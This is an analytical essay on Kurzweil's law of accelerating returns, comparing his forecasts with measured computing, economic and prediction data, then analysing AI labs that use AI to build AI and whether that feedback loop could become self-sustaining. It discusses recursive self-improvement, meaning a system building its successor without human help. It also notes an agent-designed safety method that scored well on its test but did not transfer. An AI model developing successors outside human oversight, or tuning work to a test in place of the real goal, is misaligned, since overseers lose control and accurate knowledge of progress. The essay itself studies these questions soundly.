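Other figures in the essays come from the same method. Kurzweil says that a century of progress will take only 25 years, which is correct if each decade is counted at its closing rate (10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100). A continuous sum gives 67 years of progress in 25 years, and reaches 100 in about 30. In one of the essays he republished in 2020, Kurzweil counts the whole twentieth century as about 20 years of progress at its final rate, whereas the continuous sum is about 14. The method inflates both centuries by the same factor, so it doesn't affect his comparison between them. If the rate doubles every decade, the twenty-first century will see about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth.

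Half of the total would come in the 2090s, so the total depends on the trend lasting all century. If the rate stopped rising in 2050 and stayed constant, the century would bring about 2,000 years of progress. The unit is also easy to misread. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Escape velocity*, a summary of a 2005 talk by Kurzweil, the next century will match the *last* 20,000 years. That is a much smaller claim, because progress was slower in the past. If the rate had always doubled every decade, all progress before 2000 would equal about 14 years at the 2000 rate.

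Some critics make the law more extreme than it is. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess supposes that progress doubles in 14 years, then in 7, then in 3.5, and finds that the fifteenth doubling takes about eight hours. He calls this result absurd, but it comes from halving the time at every step, which makes growth infinite within a finite time. If the rate of progress instead doubles every decade and the first block of progress takes 14 years, the next equal blocks take 7, 4.7 and 3.5 years, and the fifteenth still takes almost a year.

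### Hindsight and missing successors

Kurzweil infers the pace of progress as a whole from lists of milestones, because he has no price data for it. These lists may overcount recent events. The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that Kurzweil had chosen many of the early evolutionary events arbitrarily. The choice matters because the biological milestones lie on the line of descent that leads to people. A similar chart for the ancestors of oak trees would probably have very few entries in the last million years and would show no acceleration towards the present.

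The physicist Theodore Modis, who has worked with the same kind of lists, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. The two are hard to tell apart at first. On the simplest S-curve, growth is only 1 per cent slower than exponential when a technology has reached 1 per cent of its limit, and 10 per cent slower at 10 per cent. Kurzweil agrees that each paradigm follows an S-curve but denies that technology as a whole does, at least in this century. His computing chart supports him better than the milestones do, because speeds and prices are matters of record. It shows that computing has kept improving through several changes of paradigm, but it does not show that this will happen at the next change.

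Crooked Timber's *Singularity draft review* (2005), which discussed a draft of Kurzweil's 2005 book, noted that industry plans covered only two or three more generations of chips, enough for perhaps a hundredfold gain. After that, Kurzweil was relying on technologies that did not yet exist in usable form. He could point to four successful handovers from one technology to the next, but these are a biased sample because they come from a field famous for its progress. A field whose successor technology never arrived would not have become his main example. Four cases are also too few to support the claim, which *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) attributes to him, that the trend makes the Singularity inevitable.

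Kurzweil anticipated the objection that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. He replied that evolution needs only two resources, the order it has already built up and the variety of its surroundings, and that neither is close to running out. But his own model also needs money. In his equations, spending on computers makes growth double exponential, and that spending cannot outgrow the economy forever.

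A new technology can also fail to replace the older one. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised the problem of lock-in, in which a technology becomes hard to replace because so much else depends on it. In a reply published by Edge, Kurzweil pointed out that the Internet keeps expanding despite its huge support system. The Internet's growth shows that complexity need not prevent expansion, but it is weaker evidence about replacement, since a network can grow for decades while keeping its oldest parts.

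### The complexity brake

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that the law fails for the sciences Kurzweil most needs. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their reasoning. Human-level AI needs suitable software as well as fast hardware. To get that software, engineers must understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or invent something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely by 2045.

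Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, further progress requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. *Existential risk from AI* reproduces passages in which they add that breakthroughs in brain science come irregularly and that new discoveries often unsettle what researchers thought they knew.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that the article cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his book. He also argued that the brain is complicated but not infinitely so, that brain scanning is improving exponentially, and that researchers have already built mathematical models of several dozen brain regions. This only partly meets the objection, because better scanners produce more data, whereas Allen and Greaves were concerned with how hard it is to turn data into a theory.

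AI Impacts thought Allen had given too little evidence to settle the matter, and called for comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI. Allen and Greaves wrote that nobody could create the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. That premise now looks too strong, because engineers have since trained language models to write working software without such an understanding. The complexity brake that Allen and Greaves described could still slow any attempt to copy a brain.

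The brake also has a precise effect on Kurzweil's equations. Suppose each 1 per cent increase in knowledge makes the next discovery *b* per cent harder:

dW/dt = C2 × N × V / W^b

Growth is double exponential if *b* is zero, as in Kurzweil's model, but any *b* above zero eventually makes it an ordinary exponential with a rate of r/b. Bloom and colleagues' measurements of chip research imply that *b* is about 0.2. With research spending growing by 7 per cent a year, r/b is 35 per cent a year, which doubles computing power about every two years, as in Moore's law.

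This suggests another explanation for the shrinking doubling times in Kurzweil's chart. With *b* at 0.2, a doubling time of three years requires spending to grow by about 5 per cent a year, and a doubling time of one year requires about 14 per cent. Computing may have sped up because spending grew at an increasing rate. If so, the doubling time would stop shrinking once that rate stopped rising, and would lengthen if the rate fell.

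### Beyond computing

Kurzweil applies the law to all technology, but says people can measure it best in information technologies. Besides computing, he cites DNA sequencing, data storage and communications. Critics of the human genome project had calculated that it would take thousands of years at its original speed, yet researchers finished the fifteen-year project slightly early. He also says engineers were shrinking devices by a factor of about 5.6 in each dimension every decade, a trend he extends from electronics to machines.

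Some of his other examples measure how widely people use a technology, which can rise without any improvement in the technology. He points out that the Internet grew fourfold in two years during the 1980s, from 20,000 to 80,000 connected computers, and did so again a decade later, from 20 million to 80 million. But such growth must slow once most potential users have joined. In the discussion of *review of kurzweil the singularity is near* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter makes a similar complaint about solar power, saying that Kurzweil always cites total installed capacity and never watts per dollar.

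Transport is harder for Kurzweil to fit into the law. In his reply to Lanier on Edge, he expects new paradigms there too, but he emphasizes virtual meetings more, which increasingly replace journeys by people and deliveries of packages. Better computing has thus reduced the need for vehicles without making the vehicles much better. This substitution works when a traveller only wants to talk to someone, but it helps less when someone has to repair a damaged artery or move a solar panel into orbit.

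## Kurzweil's forecasts compared with what happened

In 2001 Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain around 2023, and that the economy's growth rate would double about every decade. Both forecasts are now old enough to check, as are more than two hundred shorter predictions he published in 1999 for 2009 and 2019.

### What $1,000 buys

Comparing chips with Kurzweil's figure for the brain, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, requires choosing a number format, the number of bits (binary digits) a chip uses for each number. The choice matters because a chip can typically do twice as many calculations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, though less precisely. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, avoids the choice by counting bit-operations, the number of calculations multiplied by the number of bits per number.

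Epoch AI adds up the peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divides the total by their purchase price, in constant 2025 dollars. A dollar bought an average of about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. The measured figures below are these values multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the number of bits.

| Calculations per second for $1,000 | Start of 2023 | End of 2025 |
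|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's fitted curve | 1.1 × 10^16 | 1.1 × 10^17 |
| Measured, 8-bit | 7.0 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^14 |
| Measured, 16-bit | 3.5 × 10^13 | 8.8 × 10^13 |

The 8-bit row is the fairer comparison, because Kurzweil assumed the simple calculations used in neural networks, which tolerate low precision. At 8 bits, $1,000 bought about 1/290 of a brain's computing power at the start of 2023 and 1/110 at the end of 2025. The series stops there, but if the trend has continued, $1,000 buys about 1/85 in late 2026. Kurzweil used dollars from about 2000, which bought nearly twice as much as today's, so correcting for inflation would shrink each gap by almost half.

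Other ways of measuring still leave the 2025 figure short of the forecast. If every bit-operation counted as a whole calculation, the figure would still be 14 times too small. Google's TPU v6e chip gives more than twice the average performance per dollar, partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, but at 8 bits it still falls short by a factor of 44. Using 32-bit numbers, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) does for a similar chart, would widen the gap. Epoch AI's figures are also generous because they leave out the cost of the rest of the server and use peak speeds from specification sheets.

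### Half the expected pace

In the mid-2020s, Kurzweil's curve doubles about every 0.9 years. Epoch AI measures a doubling time of 1.7 years since 2023 (90 per cent confidence interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years), which matches Kurzweil's curve in about 1972. An older Epoch AI analysis of graphics processors (GPUs) found even slower growth, with a doubling every 2.07 years for the GPUs that machine-learning researchers typically used and every 2.95 years for the top GPUs.

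Short periods are a poor guide to the trend in performance per dollar, which rose by only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The second rate is close to the one Kurzweil expected, but growth since 2016 has been much slower. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as powerful, so performance per dollar has risen about 37-fold, whereas Kurzweil's curve rises about 770-fold between 2016 and 2025.

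At the measured pace, $1,000 will buy one brain's worth of 8-bit calculations in late 2037, or between about 2035 and 2041 if the confidence interval is right. The gap between Kurzweil's forecasts and the measured trend widens quickly for later dates. He wrote that $1,000 of computing would match around a thousand human brains by 2030, although his own curve gives about 140. The measured trend gives 1/23 of one brain for that year.

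### What slowed and what took over

Kurzweil's explanation of Moore's law shows where his forecast went wrong. Besides the doubling of transistors every two years, he counted a doubling of circuit speed, which he attributed to electrons having less far to travel. Together these gains quadruple computing power in two years, which is a doubling every year.

The second gain largely ended in the mid-2000s. Until then, engineers had lowered the voltage as they shrank the transistors, so each transistor used less power and the chip could run faster without getting hotter. But at very low voltages, transistors leak current even when switched off. Voltage could no longer fall as fast as transistor size, so power per transistor fell more slowly, and higher clock speeds (the number of steps a processor takes each second) would have overheated the chip. Without this gain, computing power doubles every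 two years, which is close to the measured rate. The cost of each transistor also began to fall more slowly, because the newest factories were so expensive.

Chip designers used the extra transistors to do more calculations at once. GPUs, first developed for graphics, contain thousands of small processing units that work in parallel. This suits neural networks, because training them mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip can calculate many of the entries separately. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that the 16-bit performance of machine-learning chips grew by 36 per cent a year. Lower-precision formats and tensor cores, which are circuits designed to multiply such tables, brought further gains.

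Lowering precision can speed up computing only a few more times. Each halving of the number of bits roughly doubles the calculations per second, but there are only four halvings between 16 bits and one. Manufacturers now stack some chips in three dimensions, as Kurzweil expected, but the continued gains in speed came mainly from silicon chips that do many calculations in parallel.

Kurzweil was slow to notice the change. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), a review of his own record, he still called the growth of computing per dollar "perfectly smooth" and doubly exponential, using data that ended in 2008.

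### Cheaper computing and more money

AI has advanced quickly despite the slower hardware, largely because companies have spent far more on it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Computation per dollar has therefore grown only about 1.4-fold a year, so higher spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth in computation on a logarithmic scale.

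Epoch AI's data on chip sales show the same pattern. Buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Spending rose 16-fold while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so buyers got about 40 times as much computing power.

Kurzweil's model includes rising spending, but in the model that spending speeds up the discovery of better computers. Companies instead mostly bought more of the computers that already existed, which can raise total computing power very quickly, but only for a few years. If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $50 billion in five years.

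Kurzweil's curve looks too slow, however, compared with the fall in the price of AI's results. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. It estimates that this cost falls around five- to tenfold a year for frontier models, whereas Kurzweil's curve for computing rises about 2.2-fold a year. Better algorithms, better chips and economic forces all contributed to the fall. The best scores have often come from more expensive models, so the price of a fixed level of ability can fall steeply while the cost of using the best available system rises.

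Kurzweil had allowed for this kind of progress. His 2001 essay includes a table showing that the price of speech-recognition software fell from $5,000 in 1985 to $50 in 2000, while its vocabulary grew from 1,000 words to 100,000.

### The economy

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the underlying rate of economic growth would "continue to double approximately every decade". He gave 3.5 per cent a year as the fastest growth that American policymakers then considered safe. Starting from that rate, his forecast implies growth of 7 per cent in 2011, 14 per cent in 2021 and about 20 per cent in 2026. The economy would by then be roughly ten times its 2001 size. The US economy has grown by a little over 2 per cent a year on average since 2001, and is less than twice as large as it was.

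Kurzweil ridiculed as too low pension projections that, he said, assumed 3.5 per cent growth for the next fifty years. Growth has so far been lower than that. Part of his evidence was a single quarter in 2000 when labour productivity grew at 5.3 per cent, near the end of a boom he insisted was not a bubble.

Kurzweil also argued that official statistics miss improvements in quality, and cited economists whose work suggested that annual growth was at least one percentage point higher than reported. Even with a point or two added, growth is still far below 20 per cent. He had predicted that 2009 would bring continued economic expansion and falling prices outside the computer industry, but it was a year of deep recession. The New Atlantis named this prediction its favourite from a Forbes review by Alex Knapp, who judged most of the 2009 list wrong.

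The economist William Nordhaus argues in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) that whether faster computing speeds up the whole economy depends on how easily information can replace other things, since people also need goods such as food. Economists measure this ease of replacement with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two quantities caused by a 1 per cent change in their relative price.

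Suppose people spend half their money on information and half on everything else, and the relative price of information falls a hundredfold. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, people buy more information, but its share of their spending falls to 9 per cent. Further progress in computing then hardly matters to them. If the elasticity is 1.5, the share rises to 91 per cent, and total consumption starts to grow almost as fast as computing.

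The same logic applies to production. If computers can easily replace workers, businesses use more and more of them, and a growing part of the economy improves as fast as computers do. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which Nordhaus holds labour constant, makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year and sets the elasticity at 1.25. Economic growth then accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays the same, so an economy could speed up sharply without recursive self-improvement.

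Nordhaus derived six signs of an approaching singularity and looked for them in US data, but four of the trends went the wrong way. According to a forum summary, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, productivity growth should have been rising but was slowing, and capital's share of income should have been heading towards 100 per cent. According to the same summary, he concluded that there would be no singularity before 2100.

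These tests are strong evidence against Kurzweil's claim that the acceleration had already begun in the 1990s, but weaker evidence about the future. Nordhaus's published version (2021) came out before most of the spending on AI chips described above, and his argument that production needs scarce labour applied to "today's technologies". If AI becomes able to do most of a worker's tasks, the elasticity could rise. He proposed the tests as something to update over time, so later data could change the result.

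### The graded predictions

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He later counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and three wrong.

Independent graders were much harsher. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the same forecasts into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher still. For the 2019 forecasts, 34 volunteers rated 105 statements on the same scale, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported the results.

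| Graders | Year forecast | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Of the judgements on Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, 52 per cent were plainly "false". Many of the worst misses concerned virtual reality. For example, he predicted phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether someone was really in the room.

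Much of the disagreement over Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 comes from how generously graders interpret them. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted phones in pockets and iPods clipped to sleeves as meeting that description. When he assessed his prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards, he included cameras and music players as computers. He also rated some predictions as essentially correct even though the technology arrived late, because the book gave its forecasts by decade.

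The independent scores have problems too. The volunteers may not have known about every product on sale, and they gave easy and difficult predictions equal weight. Kurzweil predicted in one statement that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and in the next that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer who marked the first false and the second true gave him half marks for a failed forecast. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was far better than chance for such specific claims, but nobody has worked out what score to expect by chance. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself.

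Kurzweil repeated his own score of 86 per cent in a 2017 interview with Fortune. When asked for a failure, he named his prediction of self-driving cars by 2009. He also had a commercial reason to defend his record. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out that his ventures, including the Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day course, depended on the credibility of his vision.

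His successes are still considerable. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. He also foresaw a worldwide network connecting ordinary people to each other and to a large store of knowledge. A reader who looked through the 2019 list in about 2020 commented on Armstrong's post that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. Speech recognition, live captions and machine translation had all become useful shortly before the deadline.

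### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029, thirty years ahead. Earlier researchers, including Good, had been even more optimistic. Nordhaus recalls that the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a man can do "in our time". In 2015, Nordhaus reported estimates ranging from 10 to 100 years ahead, or roughly 2025 to 2115, which put Kurzweil's date near the early end of the range.

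Kurzweil was also partly right about the method. In 2001 he expected that computers would be able to read and model written documents by the 2010s, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. Language models do learn from enormous collections of text, and they became widely capable around the end of the 2010s. His preferred route, copying the design of the brain region by region, has contributed much less.

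Large data centres now have far more computing power than Kurzweil assigns to a human brain, but matching a brain still costs much more than the $1,000 he forecast. An Nvidia H100 chip, which cost $26,000 to $30,000, has about a tenth of a brain's computing power by his measure when it runs at 8-bit precision. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, or about 150,000 such brains. The missed $1,000 target therefore does not rule out human-level AI by 2029, but the first such systems could be expensive to run, which would limit how many of them could work on developing their successors.

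As of late 2026, the forecast is still open. Chatbots can hold a fluent conversation on almost any subject, so the Turing test looks achievable by 2029, depending on how long and how expert the questioning is. Doing basically anything a human can do is much harder, especially if it includes physical work. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. But no score on the index marks human level, so extending the trend cannot show whether 2029 is right.

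Whether Kurzweil's forecasts are judged correct may also depend on who grades them. In 2010, Kurzweil accepted predictions that were only a few years late. By that rule, his forecast of human-level AI would count as essentially correct if it came true in the early 2030s.

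## AI laboratories that use AI to build AI

Most of the work of building an AI model happens on computers, so a model that can write software can do some of it. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up machines and overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results). Claude now does much of the engineering and runs many of the experiments, while people still choose most of the goals.

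Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company says it has not reached that point. A laboratory's research could speed up a great deal without getting there, or get there and still slow down as ideas ran out.

### The work that models do

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Claude also repairs training systems. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix.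 This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates a person would have needed two to three days.

*Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The company sorted its researchers' use of coding agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use rose in every phase between January and August 2026, notably for technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small part of that use. Researchers now ask each other for technical help less often, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions.

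AI agents have completed some research projects from start to finish. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. They also note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days.

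### Faster training code and a safety problem

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the result must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

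This is a small-scale form of recursive self-improvement, because faster training code would help a company produce its next model sooner. But Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that real training runs do not speed up by nearly as much. Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons to expect such gains to run out. If a program already reaches half the speed its chip allows, rewriting it can at most double its speed. And if training has two necessary stages that cost the same, making one 52 times cheaper cuts the total cost by a factor of only 1.96. They call a burst of progress that ends in this way a growth spurt.

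In another project, agents worked on the AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each method on a scale from 0 per cent, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100 per cent, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, or roughly $22 an hour. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so the 97 per cent score is a better measure of success on the test than of progress on the safety problem.

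Anthropic has also tested whether its models can choose the next step in research. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It then showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. It rated the model's choice above the researcher's in 51 per cent of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' choices higher only about 20 per cent of the time. Models are therefore getting better at avoiding researchers' mistakes, but they would also replace many good decisions with worse ones.

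### What the laboratories count

Both companies publish figures on their own progress, which outsiders mostly cannot check.

| Measure | Company and date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
| Output with AI compared with output without it, as staff estimate it | Anthropic, March 2026 | 4 times |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% |
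| Days of agent work per day of human work | OpenAI, August 2026 | 3.1 |

Anthropic accepts that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. The fourfold figure is the median answer in a poll of 130 research staff, and the company expects the true gain was somewhat lower. OpenAI counts the hours that agents run, including hours spent on failed attempts.

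The 26 per cent comes from an index that Anthropic introduced in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated each kind of work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share at AL4 was less than 1 per cent in February. No work had reached AL5.

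Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, not how quickly research advances. If the 26 per cent took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if research has to wait for the people supervising it.

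OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, when the agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they had needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

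### When one gain pays for the next

These measures show that AI helps with AI research, but they do not show whether the help is enough to keep progress accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues state the condition for that as a product of three quantities:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms improve in the long run when research effort rises by 1 per cent, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Algorithms improve when they need less computing to train a model of a given ability. They have improved about threefold a year, and research effort (researchers and the computing they use for experiments) has also grown about threefold a year, so the estimated return is about 1.

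Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Each 2.7-fold increase in the computing used to train a model raises its score by about 6.5 points. They assume that the same proportional increase in the efficiency of algorithms raises the score equally, so doubling that efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

Suppose a new model scores one point higher, and that point makes research 15 per cent more productive. Algorithms then improve by an extra 15 per cent, which adds about one further point (0.15 × 6.5). That second point can lead to a third in the same way. If the productivity gain is below 15 per cent, each increase in score is smaller than the one before it and the extra progress dies away.

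The observed figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If staff have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's poll suggests, each point has raised their productivity by about 9 per cent. At that rate, a one-point gain leads to a further gain of 0.56 of a point, then 0.32, then 0.18, and the total, including the first point, is only 2.3 points.

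### How much the estimate depends on its inputs

The table multiplies the three quantities under different assumptions. The loop sustains itself only if the result is above 1.

| Assumptions | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Staff four times as productive, algorithms improving threefold a year | 0.56 |
| Staff only twice as productive | 0.28 |
| Staff four times as productive, but supplying only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
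| Staff four times as productive, algorithms improving 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
| Staff four times as productive, algorithms improving tenfold a year | 1.18 |

The fourfold gain in productivity is probably the weakest input. It comes from people's estimates of their own output, and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has found such estimates unreliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes this criticism of an earlier Anthropic report. A METR survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Another weakness is that the Anthropic poll asked about Mythos Preview, whereas the 16-point difference is between two other models.

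Research needs computing as well as people, so making people more productive does not raise research productivity by the same amount. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model. If their work supplies a third of research effort, quadrupling their output increases total effort by about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent per point on the index.

However, the 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and the benefit per point has probably been rising. If it rose steadily from zero, the latest point would be worth about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. On the same assumption, a twofold gain would make that point worth only about 9 per cent.

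The tenfold estimate of yearly progress in algorithms would also put the loop above the threshold, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calculation. At 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold improvement, tenfold progress would add 15 points a year to the index. Training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, which should add another 9 or 10, for a total of about 25. The index has risen by only about 14 points a year since September 2024. Either algorithms have improved slower than tenfold a year, or capability responds to them less than the calculation assumes, or the growth of training runs has recently slowed.

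Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the response of research effort without asking staff how productive they feel. They multiply the share of the research budget spent on running AI models by the value of better models rather than more copies of them. A study from 2023 implies that one point on the index is worth the same as 15 to 30 per cent more copies. A company would therefore have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI models to reach the 15 per cent threshold. Even matching the 9 per cent estimate would require between 29 and 58 per cent of the budget.

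No company publishes that share, but it is clearly rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. By mid-August, its median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 a working year. Unless running agents already takes up a very large part of research budgets, either the 9 per cent is too high or the 2023 study undervalues today's better models.

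### Faster progress without an explosion

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, close to the table's result when staff supply only a third of research effort. He still expects AI to progress extremely quickly by the standards of almost any other technology, and he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

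Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons: OpenAI's data suggest that agents can automate only short pieces of research, returns diminish, further progress needs ever more computing and money, and AI progress has not yet sped up. It also reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that progress is accelerating, but that each unit of it costs more than the last.

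METR has since found evidence that progress inside Anthropic began to accelerate in late 2025. In the passage Noahpinion quotes, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause this, and it guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The finding relies on Anthropic's private capability index and unpublished data. In *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Woodhouse reports that Anthropic has acknowledged it could be progressing twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. He thinks this would largely meet Anthropic's own definition of recursive self-improvement. It would not meet the definition in *When AI builds itself*, which requires a system that can build its successor without people.

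The pace of progress could double even if the loop cannot sustain itself. If the loop's strength is 0.5, each point of progress from extra researchers and chips eventually brings another half a point, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two points. Progress therefore settles at twice the pace that outside inputs would produce alone. At a strength of 0.8, it settles at five times that pace. A doubling could also be an early stage of a stronger loop that has not yet had its full effect, so it does not set an upper limit on the loop's strength.

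### Computing, data and judgement

The calculation changes if AI systems take over all the research. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed to run a model, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then grows in step with the efficiency of algorithms, and only the return to research has to exceed 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a return of exactly 1, but Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if the return stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, acknowledge that the estimates rely on limited data and simple models.

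A shortage of computing for experiments could prevent this. One estimate is that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing given to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59 per cent in the following week. Researchers moved about 85 per cent of the freed computing to work on other models, which suggests that they have many more experiments waiting.

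A limited supply of chips for experiments could greatly weaken the loop. If AI researchers supply a third of research effort and a fixed stock of chips supplies the rest, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only about 26 per cent. The loop then requires a return to research above 3 instead of above 1. None of the estimates that Chan and colleagues cite is that high.

Better algorithms may relieve the shortage by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, but only if experiments do not have to grow with the largest models. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data rule out an explosion through software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They think researchers might avoid the need for larger experiments by getting better at predicting large models' behaviour from small ones, which is already possible to some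 extent.

Some algorithms may also be useful only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals the size of the training run multiplied by either that size or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. If the size is 10, improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving them from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. There is evidence that past improvements helped large models more than small ones. This may be because companies looked for methods that suited the ever larger models they were building. If so, a shortage of chips might lead them to discover different methods.

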